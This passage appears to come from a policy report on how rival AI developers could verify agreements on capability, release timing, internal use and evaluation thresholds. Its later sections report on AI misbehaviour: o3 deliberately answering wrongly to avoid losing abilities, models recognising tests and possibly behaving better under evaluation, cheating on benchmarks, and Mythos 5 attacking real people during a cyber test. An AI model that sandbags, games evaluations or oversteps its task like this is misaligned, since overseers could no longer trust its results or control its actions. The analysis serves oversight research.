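where C now stands for the model's ability, D for the benchmark's difficulty, and a for how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they have taken few of the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the approach, uses no information about dates or compute. It also shows how to detect a sudden acceleration in the ability of new models, which rivals would want to know about if they had agreed to slow down.

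The resulting scores are fairly precise. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% range of 145.3 to 148.5. The best score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the error either way equals about six weeks of progress, compared with almost ten months in the worked example for compute.

This range covers only the statistical uncertainty in combining the scores. It does not account for test questions that leaked into the training data, or for a developer that trains its model to do badly on certain tasks. Leaked questions are easier to deal with, because a rival can write new ones and keep them private. Hiding an ability makes the product worse for customers, unless few of them want that ability. Tests for dangerous abilities, which most customers never use, are therefore harder to trust than tests of coding or mathematics.

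### Whether to write limits on ability

Since rivals can measure ability more accurately than training compute, an agreement might limit ability instead. It could ban the release of any model that scores above a certain level, or allow that level to rise by a set number of points a year. Such a limit would address more directly what people worry about. Developers could not get around it with better algorithms or distillation, and it would apply whether a model's ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

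Baker and colleagues point out that either kind of rule needs a separate argument that it serves its purpose. A model can stay below a limit on training operations or test scores and still be unsafe. Scher and Thiergart used pretraining compute limits as an example in their study of verification partly because better goals, such as requiring a convincing case that a system is safe, are currently hard to specify. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, which limits how much a rival can verify even with the right model and a secure way to test it.

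A limit on ability also takes effect later than a limit on compute. A developer can plan a run's compute in advance, but it learns how able the model is only by training it, so it might exceed an ability limit by accident. Rivals would find out only when the model was released, too late to undo the breach. A limit on compute can stop a run before it starts, if someone with access to the company or its hosts can check the plan. An agreement could use both limits, with developers declaring each run's compute beforehand and rivals testing the model on release.

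A fixed limit on compute becomes looser each year as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. Companies would find it harder over time to justify keeping a fixed limit on ability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models that run on a personal computer matched frontier abilities in less than a year, so companies that had agreed to stay at a certain level might soon be selling products no better than what anyone could download. The agreement would have to specify how the limit on ability rises, which requires a scale of ability that stays consistent as new benchmarks replace old ones.

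A limit that rivals check only on released models would also give developers a reason to release weaker versions and keep the strongest for their own research. Rivals can't use a model's price, speed and answers to estimate the compute behind an unreleased model either, because these estimates require a model that outsiders can use. Testing a developer's newest product therefore gives a rival only a lower bound on what the developer's best model can do. If the developer pauses its releases, as Anthropic has done with new frontier models, that lower bound stays the same even though training may continue.

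## Release timing: public launches and hidden internal use

A developer cannot release a model to the public without its rivals noticing. Customers start using the model within hours, and a rival can open an account and test it the same day. Promises about release are therefore closer to self-enforcing than any others. Because rivals can detect a breach almost immediately, the compliance condition holds whenever their response would leave the breacher worse off than keeping the promise would.

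If one developer launches early, a competitor can respond within days only if it has a comparable model ready. A competitor that still has to train one may need months, and some of the customers it loses in the meantime may not come back. Release promises are therefore most stable between developers that each have a finished model ready to release. A breach is easier to undo if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the service but cannot recall published weights.

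### What counts as a release

Developers could make several promises about a release, and each leaves public evidence that a developer can make unclear. A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's description of a model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

| Promise | What a rival sees | How a developer could blur it |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum gap between launches | Two public dates | Call the new model a preview or an update, or keep the old name |
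| Notice before a release | The launch, and the notice if rivals receive it | Describe the model vaguely, or give notice of launches that may never happen |
| Staged access, from a few partners to everyone | The public stage, and any partners who speak | Admit many partners early, or rush through the stages |
| A system card or risk report at launch | Whether the document exists, and when it appeared | Publish a thin document, or call the launch experimental |

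Suppose a developer promises to leave at least 90 days between launches. It launches one model on 1 March, opens a preview of the next model to anyone who signs up on 1 May, and announces general availability on 5 June. A rival can see all three dates but still cannot tell whether the developer broke its promise, because the gap is 61 days if the preview counts as a launch and 96 days if it does not.

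The definitions can differ widely, as they do for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave this model to selected organisations, which used it to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic's account of how AI speeds up the company's own work includes a chart of release dates that marks Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for its release. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos as an unreleased model.

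To define a release, an agreement could use the definition in *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models. Under that law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Partners that used Mythos Preview to repair their own software would probably count as users. But a developer could describe early customers as evaluators, and a rival would have trouble proving otherwise. A stricter agreement could name the permitted evaluators in advance and treat access by anyone else as a release.

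A developer can hide a small private trial from its rivals much more easily than a large one, because every partner with access might leak the news. If each partner independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance that a rival hears that month is about 10% with five partners and 64% with fifty.

Detecting silent updates, in which a developer changes a model without changing its name, requires regular testing. Suppose a rival asks a model 400 fresh questions of similar difficulty each day, and the model usually gets 60% right. Because scores vary by chance, two days' scores would have to differ by about seven percentage points before the rival could be 95% confident of a change. With 10,000 questions a day, the difference would have to be about 1.4 points. If the rival compared scores every day at this level of confidence, it would get about 18 false alarms a year.

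A real change in the scores may also have an innocent cause, such as the developer editing the model's standing instructions or letting it reason for longer, without training anything new. Comparing wrong answers from before and after the change, as Li did with pairs of models, can help show whether the weights have changed. An agreement would still have to specify how large a change counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a new report for any "substantially modified" version but leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides which versions qualify.

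A promise to give notice of a launch is easy for the recipient to check. A rival that receives the notice can compare its date with the launch date. If only a government receives the notice, the rival depends on that government to confirm that it arrived on time.

### Breaches that outsiders have alleged

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models. Journalists and researchers noticed within days. Google replied that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, before general availability. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google said it was meeting its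 commitments. Both sides agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether the commitments covered an experimental launch, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

Other companies were late with their safety frameworks, which the Seoul signatories had promised to publish by February 2025. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI published a draft that month, made up largely of placeholders, and a more complete version only in August. Anyone could see that xAI had missed the deadline and that it later published the fuller version. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul, but the two numbers do not show how many signatories were in breach, because some had published earlier and may not have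 needed an update.

Gallagher's article describes the 2026 findings of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. One finding concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The version Google launched on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance", so The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

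A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations before the launch. On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

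This inference is plausible but unproven. Longer reasoning can greatly raise a score without any change to the weights, and the 31.1% score was for Gemini 3 Pro itself, not for an earlier version of Deep Think. Rivals could have gathered better evidence by asking Deep Think obscure questions that week and comparing its mistakes with those of both Gemini models. Even then, they could not have checked Google's statement that it had privately done further evaluations.

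In OpenAI's case, the evidence came from the company's own safety report. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered the requirement for safeguards against misalignment in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, outside commentators, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a launch.

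The Midas Project also accused xAI of ignoring a limit a week after publishing it. The August framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test, and xAI then released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Rivals could read the new text, but they could not have held Anthropic to the old one. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days and to justify it. However, Gallagher reports that Anthropic had written a separate, less detailed framework to comply with the law, which left the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

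### Where breaches occur and where outsiders can look

Most of these allegations concern a document's date, absence or wording. Developers may break promises about documents unusually often, perhaps because a late report seems minor and is easy to fix. But outsiders would also find mostly late reports if developers broke all their promises equally often, because developers' websites are among the few places outsiders can check.

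Suppose that in one year developers publish ten documents late and break ten promises about internal use. If outsiders notice 90% of the late documents and 5% of the internal breaches, they will make about nine allegations about documents and probably one or none about internal use. Even if developers broke a hundred promises about internal use, outsiders would notice only about five. The number of public allegations is therefore almost useless for estimating how often developers break promises about internal use.

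Compliance scores have a similar weakness. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the 2023 commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

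A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence of compliance. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance. Without that, a low score may reflect either poor security or secrecy.

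Learning where breaches occur would require equal access to evidence about each kind of promise. An auditor that checked release dates, test records and internal use at the same company could compare how often it broke each promise. Without such an audit, a rival should treat a clean public record on release as good evidence about release but very weak evidence about anything the company does before it.

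### Months of use without a launch

A company can use a new model internally for months to speed up its own research without breaking a promise about release. This use is also harder to detect than a public launch. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a product on the market generates user reports, independent tests, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, whether or not its developer cooperates. Information about an internal model usually comes out only when the company discloses it.

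The internal version may also be more useful, and more dangerous, than the one customers eventually get. Developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. A rival that tests the released product may therefore underestimate what the developer's staff can do with the same underlying model.

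In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, expects developers to use their most advanced systems internally first and argues that they have strong incentives to keep them there. A model that automates research can help build a better one, which then does more of the research, and outsiders may see none of the intermediate models. Apollo points to GPT-4, which OpenAI held internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Models couldn't do much AI research when that interval began, so a six-month interval now would probably give a developer a much greater advantage.

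Developers have been open about wanting this advantage. Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI could meet both goals without selling either system.

The interval for Claude Mythos Preview is harder to establish. Anthropic's research staff were using it by March 2026, when the company surveyed them about their output, and Anthropic announced the model in April. The chart that separates internal access from release is quarterly, so it gives no exact date for either. Anthropic also said that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A rival can be sure that Anthropic had a head start, but cannot tell from the published statements alone whether it lasted weeks or months.

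Internal deployment may have no clear starting date. Kwon and Casper describe how an internal model can pass gradually from experiments to everyday work while engineers continue to train it, connect it to new tools and make specialised copies. Customers press a company to keep a public product stable, but internal users can accept constant changes. An agreement that limits internal deployment would therefore need to define when it begins, for example as the first day on which more than a set number of employees use the model for work other than evaluating it. Outsiders could not identify that day, but an inspector with access to the usage records could.

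METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that checks tied to release miss several kinds of harm. Before then, spies may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue goals its developers did not intend, perhaps by sabotaging research. METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, recommends testing before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before release necessary because many other harms come from outside users.

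### Discoveries as evidence of hidden models

Developers sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing its results. In October 2026 *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. Two days later Google DeepMind announced a number theory proof by AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4.

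Such results show the minimum an unreleased model can do and the latest date by which the developer must have had it. A rival can learn more by giving the same problem to the developer's public models. If those models fail repeatedly, even with plenty of computing time, the internal model is probably more capable. The rival should run this test quickly, because developers may train later models on the published proof.

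But a rival can learn little from a proof about the model that produced it or how else the developer uses that model. It might be an early version of the next product, a specialised version for mathematics, or a current model given far more computing time than any customer would pay for. Mathematicians may have guided it closely. A rival also can't tell whether the developer is using the same model to speed up AI research, which matters most for an agreement on pace.

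The developer also decides which discoveries to publish and when. It may want credit for a famous proof, but it has no such reason to announce a better training method that its model has found. A company that was secretly breaking an agreement could publish nothing. Published discoveries are therefore good evidence that a hidden model exists, but their absence is almost no evidence against it.

### How a limit on release can reward secrecy

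A developer that is free to release a model but keeps it internal gives up revenue, and a competitor may launch something similar first. If all developers agree to delay their releases, each still loses revenue, but none loses customers to the others' newer models. The agreement thus weakens the commercial pressure that would otherwise lead developers to reveal hidden models by releasing them.

The delay may also leave more compute for research, so a limit intended to slow AI development could speed it up inside the companies. Suppose a developer splits its chips equally between serving customers and research, and an agreement to hold back new models reduces the chips it needs for customers by a fifth. If it moves the freed chips to research, its research compute rises by 20%.

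Keeping the model internal also stops rivals from training their own models on its answers, testing it for weaknesses or learning from its design. So if an agreement limits only releases, a developer has good reason to keep its best model internal, use it to build the next one, and launch a much stronger product when the limit expires.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a related criticism in June 2026, objecting that Anthropic lets itself use its top model for frontier research (reproduced in Willison 2026). He argues that a company which wants a slowdown and has the best model should "ensure your org can't use it". Howard does not want to slow down AI that improves itself and would prefer to open the technology to everybody. But his criticism applies to any developer that withholds a model from the public for safety reasons and continues to use it for frontier research.

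A limit on release can still be worthwhile for preventing misuse, because criminals cannot get help from a model they have no access to, unless someone steals the weights. The limit fails mainly as a way to slow development, because an agreement would also have to cover internal use to do that.

AI Futures Project proposes that companies wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it in their AI research. A developer that finished a model on 1 January could sell it in March but could not use it to help build a successor until October. AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap", since the public would get the model before the company's own AI researchers did. It expects the rule to slow progress more when models are more capable, because they then contribute more to research.

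A rival could not verify compliance with this rule from outside, because it would not know when training had finished or which models the developer's researchers were using. The developer could also dispute the date if it continued to adjust the model, or describe its work as safety research if the agreement exempted that. AI Futures Project would have auditors look at what models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Counting the nine months from public release would make the auditors' job easier, because the starting date would be public and they would only have to establish which models the researchers used and for what. Anthropic's own 14-day wait also starts when training ends, a date that only Anthropic knows.

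### Legal duties to report internal use

Some laws and codes already require developers to report some information about internal use to regulators. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its duties on internal use apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how signatories can comply with the EU's AI Act.

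| Rule | What the developer reports about internal use | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same summaries | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Every three months |
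| EU code of practice | How it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models | The European Commission's AI Office | When it places the model on the market |

None of these reports goes to rivals. Developers send their Californian summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal, described in the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff who need to see them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, but the law requires no such report on internal use.

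Even regulators may learn little about timing. SB 53 requires developers to submit a summary of risk assessments, but does not expressly require them to report which models employees are using or when they began. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York has an independent means of verifying the summaries. New York does at least require large developers to register, so its officials know which companies to question.

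SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they launch a model. The report must give the release date, but it need not say when staff first used the model. A rival can therefore check on the developer's website that the report appeared on time, but may still learn nothing about internal use in the months before launch. The developer may also redact trade secrets, though it must describe what it removed and why.

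The European code requires more useful information, because a developer has to describe how it has used a model in developing others. But the detailed report is due only when the model reaches the market, after the period of exclusive internal use has ended. Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the developer's general safety framework, which is a high-level description of its procedures, along with reports of any serious incidents. It is also not fully settled whether the AI Act applies to purely internal models. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think this would include most internal models doing operational work, but nobody has tested this interpretation.

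These duties still make lying riskier. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. According to Gallagher, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. The risk that an employee will contradict a false report probably deters developers more than the fine.

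Charnock and colleagues suggest that a fuller disclosure could cover how a developer's internal models relate to its public ones, what share of its internal computing the internal models use, which tasks they do, and how long they work without human direction. The developer would also report scores on a few tests of AI research ability after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The public would get summaries, while auditors and regulators would see sensitive details under confidentiality rules.

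Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals a large shift of compute toward internal models, competitors may feel they have to speed up their own internal research. They would therefore have companies share figures with only auditors or regulators when publishing them might worsen the race. Rivals would then lack some of the evidence they need to check a promise about pace.

Once a model is public, the date employees began using it for ordinary work would be less sensitive than most of these details, since it reveals little about how the developer built the model. If developers published that date in every system card, rivals could calculate how long each model was in internal use before release. Rivals would have to trust the developer's date unless an auditor confirmed it, and they would still learn nothing about models that were never released.

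## Evaluation thresholds: which test results a rival can repeat

Evaluation thresholds tie a promise to what a model can do, whether or not the developer releases it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies that developers had published by December 2025. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full ability when testing it. Rivals can test any released model themselves, but testing is only part of keeping these promises, and the company does most of the rest in private.

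### From a named danger to a decision

To apply a threshold for help with biological weapons, a developer first defines the danger by describing who might use the model and for what. It then chooses tests that stand in for the danger, because nobody can safely check whether a model helps people build a real weapon. Next it draws out the model's full ability, a step evaluators call elicitation. This can mean removing the model's tendency to refuse, giving it tools and letting it make many attempts. Finally, the developer compares the results with the threshold to decide whether the model has reached it, and acts on that decision.

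| Step | What usually becomes public | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Name the danger | The wording of the threshold | Detailed assumptions about attackers |
| Choose a test | Descriptions of some tests | Private questions, and tests the company dropped |
| Draw out ability | A short account of the method | How much time, skill and compute went into it |
| Compare with the line | Some scores | Which score would have crossed the line |
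| Decide | The verdict | Who disagreed, and how staff weighed conflicting results |
| Act | Safeguards on the product, or a delayed launch | Security and limits on use during development |

Comparing results with a threshold is often the hardest step to follow from outside. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, experts worked with the model on scenarios about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026),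 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed it.

### Two thresholds for the same danger

METR quotes the biological thresholds, as of December 2025, at which OpenAI and Google DeepMind each first promise stronger safeguards.

| | OpenAI: "High" | Google DeepMind: "CBRN uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
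| Who gets the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Compared with | The tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| How much help | Enough to enable them to create the threat | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios |

A model that helped only poorly funded virologists might reach Google's threshold but not OpenAI's, while one that let novices make a known but fairly weak poison might reach OpenAI's but not Google's. Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same score and honestly reach different conclusions.

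Google's wording also requires estimates that no test of the model can supply. Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a weapon, the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a success would kill 10,000 people. The added expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If only ten groups try, it is 100 deaths a year. A rival that repeated Google's tests would still not know how many groups Google had assumed.

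Numerical thresholds are easier to check. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores. When The Midas Project accused xAI of exceeding its own limit on dishonesty, it could compare two published percentages. But a benchmark score is only a proxy for the danger.

The verdict on whether AI has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be far removed from anything a rival could test. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic later clarified the wording. The difference matters because the median researcher in Anthropic's March survey already reported about four times the output, but the rate of progress, which also depends on compute, may have risen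 much less.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz disputes the verdict on the model. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, which is too uncertain to show whether the speedup had exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's July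 models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A rival with an ordinary account could have contributed little to this dispute, because the evidence concerns the company's pace of work more than the model's answers.

### What a rival can repeat on a released model

A rival can test a released model as often as it likes, but it cannot repeat several parts of the developer's own assessment.

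Private test sets are one obstacle to repeating a developer's results. Developers withhold questions to keep the answers out of training data, and because questions about weapons might help an attacker. A rival can write similar questions, but if they are harder or easier, the scores will not be comparable.

A rival also cannot test the version without safeguards. If the public product refuses to answer a question about growing a virus, the rival learns something about the product's refusals and filters, which matter for promises about misuse, but little about whether the underlying model could answer the question.

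Human trials are expensive, and small ones give unstable results. If a developer compares 16 people who use the model with 16 who do not, and the true success rates are 50% and 31%, about 18% of honest repeats would find that the people with the model did no better than those without it. A rival that got a different result could therefore not conclude that the developer had misreported its own.

Differences in elicitation can be just as misleading. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a rival that tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and one that tries a hundred times has a 99% chance. Skilled evaluators can also raise the success rate by giving the model better tools or extra training, and a developer can usually do more of this than a rival.

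Finally, the developer and the outside tester may have examined different versions of a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, first tested an early version of Mythos Preview that differed substantially in ability from the final one, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

An outside test normally gives a lower bound on a model's ability. If a rival gets the model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it, and a developer that had denied this was wrong. If the rival fails, someone with more time or a version without safeguards might still succeed. Even the lower bound can be wrong, because models sometimes get high scores by exploiting flaws in a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A rival therefore has to examine how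 the model reached its answer before accusing anyone.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Rivals can learn more when they cooperate. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It used the same interface to the Claude models as paying programmers, but both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

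| What OpenAI tested | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hide a password in the model's instructions and try to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Conflicting instructions | Replay conversations in which users press a model to break its instructions | The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 |
| Resisting disguised requests | Ask 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
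| Invented facts | Ask factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Scheming | Run 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to lie or cheat, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the companies hardly differed |

Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average scheming rate below 25% for every model. In the other half of the exchange, Anthropic used simulated scenarios to examine misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

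OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's. It had barely adapted its tests for Claude. It had developed almost all the scheming tasks by testing them on its own smaller reasoning models, and human testers had found the conflicting instructions by attacking particular models, so the prompts might miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies' scenarios were artificial, and OpenAI's were deliberately difficult. OpenAI said they did not measure how often a model would misbehave in real use. Even within a test scenario, finding no scheming in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

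In the same exchange, an automatic grader scored the models' answers to disguised requests. OpenAI's staff read a large sample and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and o3. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 recommended lawful criteria applied equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure because it was not a blunt refusal. A rival that relied on the scores alone would have accused Anthropic, on poor evidence, of having weaker safeguards.

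A more basic limit of the exchange is that OpenAI measured what the models tended to do, while most thresholds concern what a model can do. None of OpenAI's tests measured how much a model could help somebody build a weapon. All the models were already public, so the exchange provided no evidence about what either company was using internally.

In September 2026, Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the same month that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Such work could range from sharing methods to testing each other's unreleased models, but only the testing would help much with checking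 thresholds.

### Models that suspect a test

Rivals might get full access and still be misled, because models increasingly recognise tests. One of OpenAI's 2025 tasks led o3 to believe that a high score would make its developers remove some of its abilities. The model reasoned that it should get exactly half the questions right, and chose several to answer wrongly. OpenAI stressed that it had built the task to provoke this behaviour and that such reasoning was highly atypical. But a model that did the same in a threshold test would look less capable than it was.

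AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and described the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

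Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 100 runs would almost certainly reveal the problem. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of all runs, and 100 runs would have a 33% chance of revealing the problem.

That is a worst case, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that suspicion had affected its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema found little or nothing in the system card about whether the awareness made the model behave better or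 worse, or by how much.

A rival can learn even less, because examining a model's internal activity requires access to the weights or help from the developer. Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized", so a tester who reads only the model's output will miss some of it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that behaves differently when tested may hide dangerous abilities as well as bad tendencies.

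When a model believes a test is simulated, good results lose more of their value than bad ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

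Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both have far more access than a competitor would, so if they cannot agree, a rival should not take a clean result as strong evidence of compliance.

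### A shared testing body

A body that tested every developer's models could remove several of these obstacles. It could keep one set of questions private, test versions without safeguards, spend the same effort on each model and confirm that the version it tested was the one the company released. It could then tell rivals whether a model had reached a threshold without revealing the questions or the model's weaknesses. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exchange that more standardised tools would make future rounds easier, and that independent evaluators such as AISI were particularly valuable for this.

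In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported on 15 September, citing CNN, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing whether and how to create an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. He proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them.

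AISI said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it would develop shared practices with the companies. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI did not want to impose requirements. A bill in the US Congress would give companies a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats and cyberattacks. According to Kitson, its sponsors had reportedly got it into a defence act, but AI legislation had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

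The body would need a common threshold as well as common tests, because as long as OpenAI and Google word their thresholds differently, the same result could oblige one to act and not the other. Developers might also train their models to do well on a test they knew was coming, and models might learn to recognise it. If a shared test missed a danger, it would miss it at every company. OpenAI found some of Anthropic's unfamiliar scenarios useful for this reason, which suggests that rivals should keep running their own tests alongside any shared ones.

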